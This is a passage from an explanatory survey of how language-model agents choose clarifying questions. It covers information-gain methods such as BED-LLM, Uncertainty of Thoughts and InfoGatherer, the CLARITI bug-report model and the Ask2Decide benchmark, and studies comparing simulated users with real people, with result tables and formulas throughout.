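BED-LLM then gives the model this list of fifteen hypotheses, and the model writes fifteen candidate questions that should divide it fairly evenly. For each question and hypothesis, BED-LLM reads the probabilities of the possible answers directly from the model's output and uses them to calculate expected information gain. Fifteen hypotheses may be enough, since in one game that the researchers examined closely, ten produced the same ranking of five questions as 85.

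In tests, a second model knew the target and answered the questions. The table shows the share of games won with twenty questions, averaged over six models that asked them.

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| BED-LLM | 86% | 74% | 52% |
| Choosing by answer entropy | 76% | 55% | 42% |
| Choosing the most even split | 75% | 52% | 40% |
| Measuring uncertainty about the target directly | 61% | 39% | 28% |
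| Letting the model pick from BED-LLM's candidate questions | 50% | 35% | 30% |
| Reasoning before each question | 44% | 41% | 34% |
| Plain prompting | 36% | 28% | 27% |
| BED-LLM without its corrections to the list | 33% | 29% | 18% |

BED-LLM more than doubled the success rate of plain prompting in 10 of the 18 combinations of model and category. Choudhury and colleagues report an average gain of 37.4 percentage points, slightly less than the 40 points calculated from these results. Part of the gain comes from better guessing, because BED-LLM also draws its final guess from the corrected list.

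The comparison with letting the model pick is more precise, because the model had the same kind of corrected list and candidate questions but chose the question that seemed most informative instead of calculating a score. It won 32 points fewer on average. The last row shows that a careful calculation over a bad list of hypotheses is no better than plain prompting.

The fourth row concerns how an agent estimates a question's information gain. The agent can have the model assume a hypothesis and predict the answer, as BED-LLM does, or assume an answer and predict the hypothesis. In theory both methods give the same information gain, but a language model's predictions aren't consistent enough for this to hold in practice. A model can give a sensible probability for "yes", but its probabilities for thousands of possible names are much less reliable. On one set of games, the second method also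 took about 17 times as long as the first. BED-LLM took between five and six times as long as plain prompting.

The 20% cut-off is crude. If an answer has a probability of 95% under one hypothesis and 25% under another, BED-LLM keeps both with equal weight, although Bayes' rule would make the first almost four times as likely as the second. A mistake by the respondent does more harm. If the resident wrongly says that nobody paid for anything in the building, BED-LLM discards the cinema and rejects it every time the model suggests it again. Learning-to-Ask uses naive Bayes, so later answers can outweigh the mistake.

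### Planning ahead and splitting solutions

BED-LLM looks only one question ahead. The earlier *Uncertainty of Thoughts* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) simulates several turns of the conversation. For each candidate question, the model considers a yes and a no answer, works out which possibilities would remain, and writes follow-up questions for both cases. It repeats this for up to three questions in a row. With three candidates at every turn, three questions give 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 216 possible conversations.

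If a fraction $p$ of the remaining possibilities would lead to a yes, the question earns the reward

$$\frac{-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)}{1+|2p-1|/\lambda}$$

The top of the fraction is the information gain when every possibility leads to a definite answer. The bottom penalises uneven splits further, and a smaller $\lambda$ makes the penalty stronger. With $\lambda = 1$, the reward is 1 for an even split and 0.54 for a split of three to one, which would be 0.81 without the penalty. The agent adds up the rewards along each imagined conversation and asks the question with the highest expected total.

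To calculate this total, the agent averages over the possible follow-up questions, although in the conversation it would choose the best one. Suppose one follow-up would halve the remaining possibilities and two others would rule nothing out. The agent values the next turn at a third of a point, when it could expect a full point. Hu and colleagues also found that looking one step ahead worked well, so it isn't clear how much of the method's success comes from planning further ahead.

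"Uncertainty of Thoughts" tests its method (UoT) on the game of twenty questions, medical diagnosis and technical troubleshooting. The table shows GPT-4's success rates with plain prompting and with UoT, each with and without a list of all possible answers.

| | Plain, with list | UoT, with list | Plain, no list | UoT, no list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 common items | 50.5% | 71.2% | 48.6% | 55.3% |
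| Larger set of things | 30.5% | 37.5% | 16.5% | 28.0% |
| 5 diseases | 91.3% | 97.0% | 44.2% | 49.1% |
| 15 diseases | 72.3% | 88.0% | 45.7% | 67.4% |
| 153 technical faults | 43.7% | 67.3% | 38.4% | 43.5% |

The paper's headline figure is an average relative improvement of 38.1% over the success rate of plain prompting, across five models. For GPT-4, the average gain was about 15 percentage points with the list and 10 without it. In the task with five diseases, the list helped far more than the planning, since it more than doubled the success rate of plain prompting. An agent trying to learn something new from people rarely has such a list.

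*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) applies the loop to vague requests, using complete solutions to the task as the hypotheses. In one example, a user requests a function that searches for an item in a list, and the model writes four programs that all fit the request. One returns true or false, two return the item's position, and one returns every position where the item occurs.

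The agent could ask whether the user wants a true-or-false answer, which would separate one program from the other three and provide 0.81 bits of information. It could instead ask what should happen if the item isn't in the list. In that case, one program returns "false", one returns nothing, one returns an error message and one returns an empty list, so the answer would identify the right program and provide 2 bits.

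Kobalczyk and colleagues recommend questions with a few answers that divide the solutions evenly. A question with $n$ possible answers can provide at most $\log_2 n$ bits, so listing every solution would allow the most information, but the user would have to examine them all. The researchers also treat all the sampled solutions as equally likely, since a model's estimate of what most users want may be wrong for this particular user.

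Both methods assume that each hypothesis allows exactly one answer to each question. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem, since a patient with COVID may not have a fever. Choudhury and colleagues regard the two methods as variants of a rule that chooses the question that splits the hypotheses most evenly. In their own tests, that rule won 55% of games on average and BED-LLM won 71%, though their version of the rule didn't plan ahead.

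### Weighing each question against its cost

Unlike these scores, the value-of-information rule determines when another question is worth the respondent's time. To apply it, Dong and colleagues have a language model assign a probability to each item on a fixed list, such as fifteen diseases. For each possible answer to a candidate question, the model then estimates the probabilities again as if the respondent had given that answer. With five candidate questions and two possible answers to each, the model makes ten of these hypothetical updates per turn.

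The table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash's average reward on a mixture of animal-guessing and diagnosis tasks. The alternatives to the rule were asking a fixed number of questions, stopping at a fixed level of confidence, and never asking. For each penalty for asking, the researchers tried nine settings and reported the best, so the rule was compared with methods tuned in hindsight.

| Cost per question | Value-of-information rule | Best alternative |
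|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

The rule scored higher at the three lower costs, by as much as 1.36 points, and lower at the two higher ones. At a cost of 0.20, the best policy was never to ask, which the rule allowed. The agent must have asked questions that were worth less than their cost, so it probably overestimated how much the answers would help. The model's stated confidence was reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases, where a correct answer earned ten times as much.

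Dong and colleagues supplied the candidate questions in advance, so their results show how well the rule decides whether to ask and which question to choose, but not how well it works when a model has to write the questions itself.

### Separating ignorance from probability

A single set of probabilities may not show how little an agent knows. Suppose a patient has a sore throat and a cough, and the possible causes are an allergy, flu and COVID. An agent that knows nothing more might give each cause a probability of one third. It would give the same probabilities if it knew of a large study that found the three causes equally common in such patients, although it would then know much more.

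*INFOGATHERER* (2026) describes an agent that distinguishes these cases using Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets it assign belief to groups of hypotheses as well as single ones. After the study, the agent assigns one third of its belief to each cause. Without any information, it assigns all its belief to the group "allergy, flu or COVID" and none to any single cause.

If $m(A)$ is the belief assigned to group $A$, and $|A|$ is the number of hypotheses in it, the agent's uncertainty has two parts:

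$$\underbrace{\sum_A m(A)\log_2\left(2^{|A|}-1\right)}_{\text{nonspecificity}}\;-\;\underbrace{\sum_A m(A)\log_2 m(A)}_{\text{discord}}$$

Nonspecificity measures how much belief the agent still assigns to groups, and discord measures how much its beliefs conflict. After the study, nonspecificity is 0 and discord is 1.58 bits. With no information, nonspecificity is 2.81 bits and discord is 0. The agent first asks the questions that should reduce nonspecificity most, then tries to reduce discord once nonspecificity is low.

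Contradictory evidence also increases the agent's ignorance. Suppose one passage in a medical textbook leads the agent to assign 0.8 of its belief to flu and 0.2 to the whole group of possible causes, while another leads it to assign 0.8 to COVID and 0.2 to the whole group. Multiplying these values gives 0.16 for flu, 0.16 for COVID and 0.04 for the whole group. The remaining 0.64 is contradictory because it would require both flu and COVID to be the single cause. The agent adds this 0.64 to the whole group, which then has 0.68.

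To decide, the agent divides the belief on each group equally among its members. If it has 0.5 on flu, 0.3 on "flu or COVID" and 0.2 on the whole group of three, flu gets 0.5 + 0.15 + 0.07, or about 72%. The agent answers once a hypothesis reaches 85%. If none does within fifteen turns, it declines to answer.

The agent builds its network of causes and symptoms from textbooks or legal documents, so it doesn't rely only on what the model learned in training. The tests used 1,273 medical and 211 legal exam questions with some missing details that a simulated client could supply. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the average number of turns in brackets.

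| Method | Legal, GPT-5 nano | Legal, Qwen3 32B | Medical, GPT-5 nano | Medical, Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides for itself whether to ask | 17.1 (2.6) | 15.4 (2.2) | 41.6 (2.1) | 39.2 (1.8) |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts | 32.8 (4.9) | 60.8 (5.1) | 63.8 (7.6) | 59.5 (8.3) |
| InfoGatherer with ordinary probabilities | 61.3 (6.2) | 57.9 (5.7) | 67.5 (8.3) | 64.2 (8.0) |
| InfoGatherer | 66.5 (5.9) | 64.3 (5.4) | 69.3 (7.4) | 68.1 (7.1) |

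Only the last two rows isolate the effect of representing ignorance separately, since both versions use the same documents. The improvement was 5 to 6 points on legal questions and 2 to 4 on medical ones, with slightly fewer turns. With 211 questions, each legal success rate has a typical error of about 3 points, so some of the difference could be chance, although there was an improvement in all four comparisons.

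When GPT-5 nano used reference documents written by a language model, its success rate rose from 69.3% to 74.6% on medical questions but fell from 66.5% to 64.1% on legal ones.

### Training a model to ask what people can answer

The methods described so far leave the language model unchanged. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) instead trained a small model, CLARITI, to write questions about incomplete software bug reports. CLARITI asks all its questions at once, and a separate coding agent then tries to fix the bug. The researchers wanted questions that were relevant, meaning the answer helps fix the bug, and answerable by the person who reported it.

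To measure relevance, they sorted the contents of bug reports into six categories, such as error messages and software versions. They then removed one to three categories from each report and had the coding agent attempt 700 of the shortened versions. Its success rate fell from 43.8% with the full reports to 23.7% with the shortened ones.

They used Shapley values to estimate how much each category contributed. A Shapley value is the average difference a piece of information makes across every order in which the pieces could arrive. Suppose the agent fixes 20% of bugs with neither an error message nor a version number, 40% with only the message, 30% with only the version and 44% with both. The message adds 20 points if it comes first and 14 if it comes second, so its value is 17. The version adds 10 or 4, so its value is 7. The table shows the resulting weights and how two models distributed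 their questions.

| Category | Weight | GPT-5's questions | CLARITI's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error information | 0.340 | 10.2% | 26.4% |
| Implementation details | 0.184 | 16.4% | 12.3% |
| Version and environment | 0.163 | 19.5% | 16.1% |
| Steps to reproduce the bug | 0.143 | 30.2% | 19.6% |
| Expected behaviour | 0.105 | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| External references | 0.065 | 2.2% | 5.5% |

These weights are rough. Their margins of error overlap, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues treat the order as indicative only. The weights also come from statistical models that used the categories present to predict whether the agent would succeed. The models were right over 80% of the time, which the paper compares with 52% for always predicting the more common outcome. But if the agent fixed only 23.7% of the bugs, always predicting failure would be right about 76% of the time.

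To measure answerability, GPT-5 compared each question with the shortened and full versions of the report. A question was answerable if only the full version contained the answer, redundant if the shortened version already contained it, and unanswerable if neither did. Answerable questions, such as "Share the stack trace" (the program's record of where it failed), tended to be about something the person could see, copy or do. A typical unanswerable question was "What is the middleware execution order?"

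CLARITI first learned from 3,000 example sets of questions, and then from four rewards:

$$r = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(r_{\text{non-redundancy}} + r_{\text{diversity}} + r_{\text{answerability}} + r_{\text{relevance}}\right)$$

The first three are the shares of questions that aren't redundant, that aren't generic or repetitive, and that are answerable. The fourth is the average weight of the questions' categories. The order matters because a set of questions that fails one stage earns nothing at later ones. Without the redundancy check, CLARITI could earn the answerability reward by asking for facts it already has, since the full report contains those too.

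The test used 250 shortened reports. A simulated user answered from the full versions.

| Method | Bugs fixed | Answerable questions | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | – | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 33.9% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 36.9% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 37.3% | 3.0 |
| Full report, no questions needed | 41.6% | – | – |

CLARITI led GPT-5 by only three bugs, so the two are equally good, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. Most of the questions from both were still unanswerable. On average, CLARITI got about 1.1 answers per report and GPT-5 about 1.9. CLARITI did as well with fewer answers, probably because more of its questions were about errors.

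The evidence is less clear that the answerability reward caused the improvement. When trained without that reward, the model fixed only 24.4% of bugs, barely more than with no questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions confuse the coding agent. But the share of answerable questions fell only from 37.3% to 34.1%, and GPT-5 nano fixed 29.6% of bugs with a similar share of answerable questions. Before training with rewards, 38.2% of the model's questions were answerable, yet it fixed only 24.2% of bugs. Something else about the questions must have changed as well.

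The test of answerability is also only a proxy for what people know, as the researchers acknowledge. Someone who reports a bug may know their Python version without having mentioned it, or could run a command and send the result. The proxy counts questions about either as unanswerable, and the simulated user can't answer them. Conversely, a full report may contain details that the person added only after help from someone else. CLARITI has therefore learned to predict what a complete bug report usually contains, which may differ from what the person who reported the bug could say if asked.

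### Where the loop breaks

All these methods depend on the model's beliefs, and careful scoring can't make up for a list of hypotheses that omits the correct answer. If the demolished building was a telephone exchange and the model's list doesn't include one, the agent will ask sensible questions about the wrong possibilities. BED-LLM might recover because it adds hypotheses throughout the conversation, but an agent with a fixed list can't.

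Choosing questions is hardest on unfamiliar subjects, because the model is less likely to think of the right hypothesis and its predicted answers are less reliable. An agent also has the most to learn from people about these subjects.

Most of the methods also leave "unknown" out of the possible answers. Uncertainty of Thoughts considers only yes and no answers. Kobalczyk and colleagues mention that people may answer "I don't know", but treat this as random noise and don't model it. In a test of BED-LLM on people's taste in films, the simulated users could choose "none of the above" when no option fit, which is different from not knowing the answer.

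Leaving out the chance that the person doesn't know the answer inflates the scores of questions that few people can answer. For example, asking whether the demolished building had a cellar might divide the four hypotheses evenly and so score 1 bit, more than any question in the first table. But suppose the person was a small child at the time and has a 90% chance of not knowing, whatever the building was. The question then yields only 0.1 bits on average.

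Adding "unknown" as a third answer needs no new mathematics, but the model then has to predict what this person doesn't know. The table in Learning-to-Ask contains records of this, whereas a language model has to make the prediction without them. When a client gives a vague answer, InfoGatherer leaves some belief on the whole group of possibilities, so the answer doesn't mislead it. But it considers only definite answers when choosing a question, so it can still prefer questions that the client can't answer.

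Finally, a model may ask too few questions. In the InfoGatherer experiments, the simplest method told the model to answer only if the conversation explicitly contained everything it needed, and otherwise to ask a question. The model could take up to fifteen turns but stopped after about two on average. On four-option legal questions, it was right 15% to 17% of the time, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

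Models can also ask too many questions. When instructed to write questions, GPT-5 wrote about five per bug report, most of them unanswerable. Models seem to have difficulty judging whether a question is needed. Kobalczyk and colleagues suggest that the text models learn from contains few clarifying questions, while *INFOGATHERER* attributes the problem to training that rewards confident answers. These experiments don't directly support either explanation. They also don't show whether the models failed to detect that information was missing or detected it and answered anyway.

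## How real people answer, compared with simulated respondents

Researchers trained or tested most of the methods described so far with simulated respondents, such as the simulated players in Learning-to-Ask. Real people can ignore a question, answer only part of it, or know something without being able to explain it. Fewer studies have put an agent's questions to real people and measured the replies.

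### Asking strangers about their photos

In *Socially situated artificial intelligence enables learning from human interaction*, Krishna, Lee and colleagues (2022) had an agent spend eight months posting questions as comments on strangers' Instagram photos. It asked, for example, what some light posts were made of. Each comment began with a statement that it came from a computer science research project. The agent used the answers to train a vision model, a program that answers questions about images.

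The people it asked had posted the photos themselves, so they usually knew the answer. The main difficulty was getting them to reply. The agent therefore learned to choose questions that earned a high reward:

$$R = \alpha\, R_{\text{interaction}} + (1-\alpha)\, R_{\text{knowledge}}$$

$R_{\text{interaction}}$ is the estimated chance that people will answer the question, based on which earlier questions they answered. $R_{\text{knowledge}}$ measures how uncertain the vision model is about the answer. For instance, once the model can recognise deer, questions about deer score lower. The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1.

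Response-discounted scoring multiplies the vision model's uncertainty by the chance that people will answer, while this reward adds the two, so the rules can choose different questions. Suppose the model's uncertainty is 1 for one question, but only 2% of people would answer it, and both values are 0.5 for another question. With equal weights of 0.5, the weighted sums are 0.51 and 0.50, so an agent using this reward prefers the first question. The products are 0.02 and 0.25, which favor the second. Krishna and colleagues didn't compare the two rules.

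They compared the full agent with three others. Two used only one part of the reward. The third used both parts but could produce any sequence of words, whereas the others chose from a compact representation of questions that people typically ask.

| Agent | Questions answered at the end | Vision model's accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 33%, up from 22% | 39.4% |
| Knowledge reward only | 12.3% | 31.4% |
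| Interaction reward only | Highest of the four | No improvement |
| Both rewards, any wording | 6% | Data not useful |

(One sentence in the paper gives the 12.3% and 6% the other way round.)

The agent rewarded only for knowledge asked long, difficult questions, such as whether some tools were designed for left-handed or right-handed people. The agent rewarded only for interaction kept asking easy questions about colours and the time of day. The agent with unrestricted wording became incoherent, so people stopped replying and it had little feedback to learn from. The researchers ended its run early.

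The full agent got about 70,000 answers from 236,000 questions, while the knowledge-only agent got about 30,000 from 275,000. Each answer improved the vision model about equally in both cases, so the full agent did better mainly because more people replied.

Better wording could have raised the response rate only slightly. When people edited the agent's questions to make them more appealing, 37% received an answer. The agent learned to ask less often about how many objects there were, what people were doing, and why. This was a reasonable way to get replies, but an agent that learns this way can stop collecting a whole kind of knowledge because people find it tiresome to provide.

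### Measuring whether a missing fact matters

*From Questions to Decisions* introduces Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks that tests whether agents ask about the uncertain facts that affect what they should do. The tasks include routing vehicles, assigning nurses and scheduling flights. The agent receives a short request and incomplete records. An operator, played by a person or a program, knows facts about the day that are missing from the records, such as a truck breakdown.

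The operator answers only questions about a specific object, such as when vehicle 1 must be back. If the agent asks whether there are any other constraints, it learns nothing. After asking its questions, the agent submits a plan, which it can revise up to twice if the operator rejects it.

The benchmark gives each plan a loss. An unworkable plan has a loss of 1. Otherwise, the loss is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to a maximum of 1. The value of a missing fact is its regret:

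$$\Delta = \min_x \max\{\ell_{\text{without}}(x),\; \ell_{\text{with}}(x)\}$$

Here $\ell_{\text{without}}(x)$ is the loss of plan $x$ if the fact doesn't hold, and $\ell_{\text{with}}(x)$ is its loss if it does. For each plan, the formula takes the larger of the two losses. The regret is the smallest of these across all plans, so it measures how badly the safest plan can turn out.

In one task, the agent plans rides for two vehicles. According to the records, vehicle 1 can return as late as 11:40, but the operator knows that it must be back by 10:00. Suppose the shortest plan is 100 km with the later return and 135 km with the earlier one. (These distances are invented.)

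| | Loss if 11:40 is right | Loss if 10:00 is right | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km plan | 0 | 1, because it is unworkable | 1 |
| 135 km plan | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |

An agent that doesn't ask should choose the 135 km plan, which gives a regret of 0.35. The benchmark's regret for this fact is 0.353.

The operator also knows that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40. This sounds just as important, but the best plan is the same whether or not it is true, so its regret is zero. The researchers call such a fact a twin. An agent that asks about everything will uncover twins too, while one that reasons about its plan should mostly uncover facts that affect which plan is best. Of the benchmark's 235 hidden facts, 95 are twins.

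A fact can also affect the result without affecting the decision. In a task about blending sweets, correcting the price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so there is no reason to ask about the price.

Regret depends on what else the agent knows. The regret for the 10:00 return falls from 0.353 to 0.007 once the agent knows all the other hidden facts. The regret for the rule that no ride may exceed 25 minutes rises from zero to 0.141 once the agent knows the rest. A greedy agent could miss the ride limit because, like whether Ann and Ben live in the same city, it matters only in combination with other facts.

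Unlike the value of information, regret does not depend on probabilities, so a very unlikely breakdown can have high regret even if asking about it would rarely help.

### What people left out

In the human study, 19 participants played the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks. They weren't professional dispatchers or planners, so the researchers gave them notes on the hidden facts, a check of each plan, and optional hints about which note a question concerned. The planning agent was the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

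The researchers compared the participants with two simulated operators. The default operator was a language model with the same notes and answering rules as the participants. CalOp was a version of it calibrated on the human sessions.

| | People | Default operator | CalOp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of a reply, in characters | 24.2 | 35.1 | 25.3 |
| Hidden facts given per reply | 1.36 | 1.24 | 1.41 |
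| Replies to a wrong plan that left out the correcting fact | 43% | 7% | 48% |
| Average loss of the final plan | 0.117 | 0.085 | 0.100 |

People often responded to a wrong plan by saying only that it was wrong. The default operator nearly always added the fact the agent needed, such as that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00. An agent tested with that operator can therefore skip a question, submit a bad plan and still get the answer.

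The agent's first plan was unworkable in 49% of sessions with the default operator and 33% of sessions with people. After revisions, the figures were 6% and 8%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

CalOp produces each reply in three steps:

1. It randomly chooses how to behave, using the rates observed in the human sessions. It decides, for example, whether to correct a plan or merely reject it, how long the reply should be, and how many facts to include.
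2. A language model selects the notes that the agent's question is about.
3. The language model writes the reply, imitating real replies from other tasks.

The researchers compared the operators with people on eleven measures of how they reply. The average relative difference from the human figure was 0.213 for CalOp and 0.395 for the default operator. For leaving out the correcting fact, the difference was 0.12 for CalOp and 0.84 for the default operator. CalOp might match new people less closely, because the researchers chose the one of five versions with the smallest average difference and had used some of the replies in the comparison for calibration.

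CalOp also imitates the average participant. If one person always explains what is wrong and another never does, CalOp mixes the two habits within a single conversation. An agent trying to learn how helpful its current respondent is would find no consistent pattern.

### What the models asked about

The researchers used CalOp to test four language models on all 43 tasks. The last two columns show the share of each kind of fact that each model uncovered before submitting its first plan.

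| Model | Questions per task | Unworkable first plans | Facts that matter | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% |

When the models received every hidden fact at the start, only 5% to 28% of their first plans were unworkable. Most of the failures therefore came from missing information rather than an inability to plan.

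The three models that asked regularly uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the twins, only slightly better than an agent that can't tell the two apart. This small advantage disappeared on the 17 largest tasks with exact regret values, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and uncovered 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the twins.

An agent could use its planning software to choose better questions. Before asking when vehicle 1 must be back, it could work out whether an earlier return would change the plan, and skip the question if it wouldn't. The researchers suggest ranking questions this way but didn't test it.

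Feedback hid much of the difference between the models. The three that asked questions regularly had average losses between 0.60 and 0.82 on their first plans, but between 0.42 and 0.45 after revisions. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, yet its loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 because it learned from each rejection that something was wrong. A test that scores only the final plan would therefore be a poor measure of how well a model asks questions.

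On 24 tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash submitted more unworkable first plans with CalOp, the more realistic operator, than with the default operator (16 versus 14), but it also finished with more optimal plans (20 versus 17). This comparison used one run per task, and no people played the operator on the same tasks, so it doesn't show which operator gave the more accurate scores.

### How simulated users differ from people

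Larger studies have found similar differences in customer service. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared how 451 people and 31 language models played customers in 165 tasks, such as booking a flight or returning a purchase.

For each habit, they scored the match between a model and people as

$$\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H} \times 100$$

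where $M$ is how often the model shows the habit and $H$ is how often people do. If people express uncertainty in 20% of their messages and a model does so in 5%, the score is 40. The researchers then combined habits, task outcomes and users' ratings of the agent into an index from 0 to 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best model scored 76.0.

The simulated customers were too cooperative and too similar to one another. They gave all their details at the start, expressed too little uncertainty, and, when the agent made a mistake, quietly changed course instead of objecting. As a result, agents succeeded more often with them than with people. A more capable model didn't reliably help, and four models trained to imitate users or sound human scored only 47 to 67.

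Simulated respondents' lack of uncertainty matters most when an agent has to predict who will answer "unknown". *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which simulated participants answered more accurately than people and simulated pupils knew too much for their role. A language model playing someone who knows little about basketball may still know which position Tim Duncan played. Simulated respondents therefore give poor estimates of response probabilities unless researchers calibrate them on real people's "unknown" answers.

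The errors go in both directions, so researchers can't correct for them by subtracting a fixed amount. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users made agents look worse than they were on difficult tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. Changing the language model that played the user altered an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Simulated users were least reliable as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

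Some simulated users are convincing to an observer. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators saw pairs of programming sessions and had to pick the one with a real user. They picked the simulated user in 46% of 312 judgements, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But an observer can't easily tell whether a user knows too much or gives facts away too readily, and these differences affect an agent's questions most.

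Imperfect simulated users can still be useful for training. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained a small language model to ask what should be in an image. They took detailed descriptions of images, hid some of the details, and rewarded the model based on the share it recovered. Some simulated users ran out of patience, so the model had to ask its most useful questions early.

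They then tested it with 76 people in 456 sessions. It helped people match a reference image more closely than the untrained model did, with fewer questions and in less time, so the training carried over to real users. But people can answer most questions in this task by looking at the reference image, so the experiment didn't test whether the model avoids questions that people can't answer. CLARITI, the model that *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained to ask about software bugs, tries to avoid such questions, but its test used a simulated user.

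A realistic simulated user would also have to change during the conversation, because answering questions affects how people behave afterwards. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people recommendations for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Two of every three recommendations broke a requirement the participant had been given, for example by suggesting a lock that would arrive in two weeks instead of one.

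| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered the assistant's questions accepted 60% of its wrong recommendations when the mistake was on a subject it had asked about, compared with 43% when the mistake was about something else. They may have assumed that the assistant had understood them. An agent that relies on people to correct it will therefore probably get fewer corrections after it has asked questions, so their silence isn't strong evidence that it is right.

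### Facts that people don't think to mention

People often know something useful but don't realise the agent needs it. This is a common problem in software development, where an analyst interviews clients to find out what a new program should do. In *LLMREI*, Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025) had the language model GPT-4o conduct 33 such interviews. Students played the owner of a ski resort or a hair salon, using a written description of the business.

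With a prompt of three sentences, the model fully uncovered 61% of the requirements and partly uncovered another 13%. It did not uncover significantly more with a much longer prompt that gave detailed guidelines. The model made about as many common mistakes as trained students had in an earlier study, but the researchers had no figures for how many requirements those students would have found.

The interviewees had the requirements in writing, so this was an easier test than interviewing a real client. The model still missed about a quarter of the requirements. It also ended interviews quickly when people seemed short of time, which was polite but left some subjects unexplored. Because the interviews were in writing, it couldn't notice a hesitation or change of tone that might have prompted a human interviewer to ask more.

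Sometimes the interviewing model supplied the answer itself. When it asked one participant how a customer would make a booking, the participant wasn't sure and asked for help, so the model described a possible process. If a participant accepts such a suggestion, the model has recorded its own idea as the client's requirement.

A checklist can help the agent ask about things the client hasn't thought of. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *From Chat to Interview*, built one automatically from descriptions of other websites. It has three levels, going, for example, from interaction to search to how to sort the results. During the interview, the agent picks the most relevant item it hasn't covered, and skips a whole group if the client doesn't need it.

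In 101 simulated interviews about websites, this agent uncovered 69% of the requirements that the client hadn't stated. The same language model uncovered 13% without special instructions and 39% with Korn and colleagues' short prompt. The difference was largest for visual style, where the checklist raised the share from 9% to 55%. The other interviewers rarely asked about style, although a client could easily answer such questions.

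The simulated client had a definite answer to every relevant question, but a real client may have no view about colours until the agent asks, and then make one up. Six people who tried the checklist agent rated its effectiveness at 5.9 out of 7, compared with 5.1 for the next best interviewer, but the study doesn't report how many of their requirements it found. A checklist also can't prompt a question about something that no earlier project needed.

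### Knowledge that people can't put into words

Experts are often good at something without being able to explain how they do it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi described this tacit knowledge by saying that "we can know more than we can tell". Even a cooperative expert may therefore give an incomplete answer when asked for the rule they follow.

In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could work out the rule expert tutors follow from how they reply to a child's mistake in mathematics. An earlier project had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their explanations into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues instead gave GPT-4o 320 tutoring conversations, each with a novice's and an expert's reply, and had it write a guide to how experts respond.

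They then recruited people who had never tutored mathematics, gave each person one of the guides or none, and had them reply to children's mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for how useful and how caring they were.

| Guide | Average shortfall from experts' replies |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Written by GPT-4o without seeing any conversations | 0.48 |
| Based on interviews with experts | 0.43 |
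| Written by GPT-4o from the conversations | −0.09 |

The guide based on conversations did best, and the novices who used it scored about as well as the experts. But most of its advantage over the experts' own guide came from more caring replies, and the difference in usefulness wasn't statistically significant. GPT-4o's guide told people to begin by acknowledging the child's effort, and about 60% of their replies started with something like "Good try".

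The experts' guide did mention encouragement, so this doesn't show that they couldn't explain its value. But the guide listed it as one of about ten options at each of two steps, which is harder for a beginner to follow than a direct instruction. The difference might have been smaller if the interviewers had asked the experts to write simple instructions for beginners.

The experts' replies in the study came from an earlier project that had shown them each mistake and asked how they would have responded. An agent can do the same with a tutor. It can describe a child who thinks a five-sided shape is an octagon and ask what the tutor would say next, rather than asking how the tutor decides what to say.

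This takes more questions than asking for the rule directly. When GPT-4o wrote its guide from only one to three conversations, the results were unstable and no better than the experts' replies. The rule may also be wrong, because the model inferred it. The agent can test the rule by predicting the expert's answer on a new case before asking.
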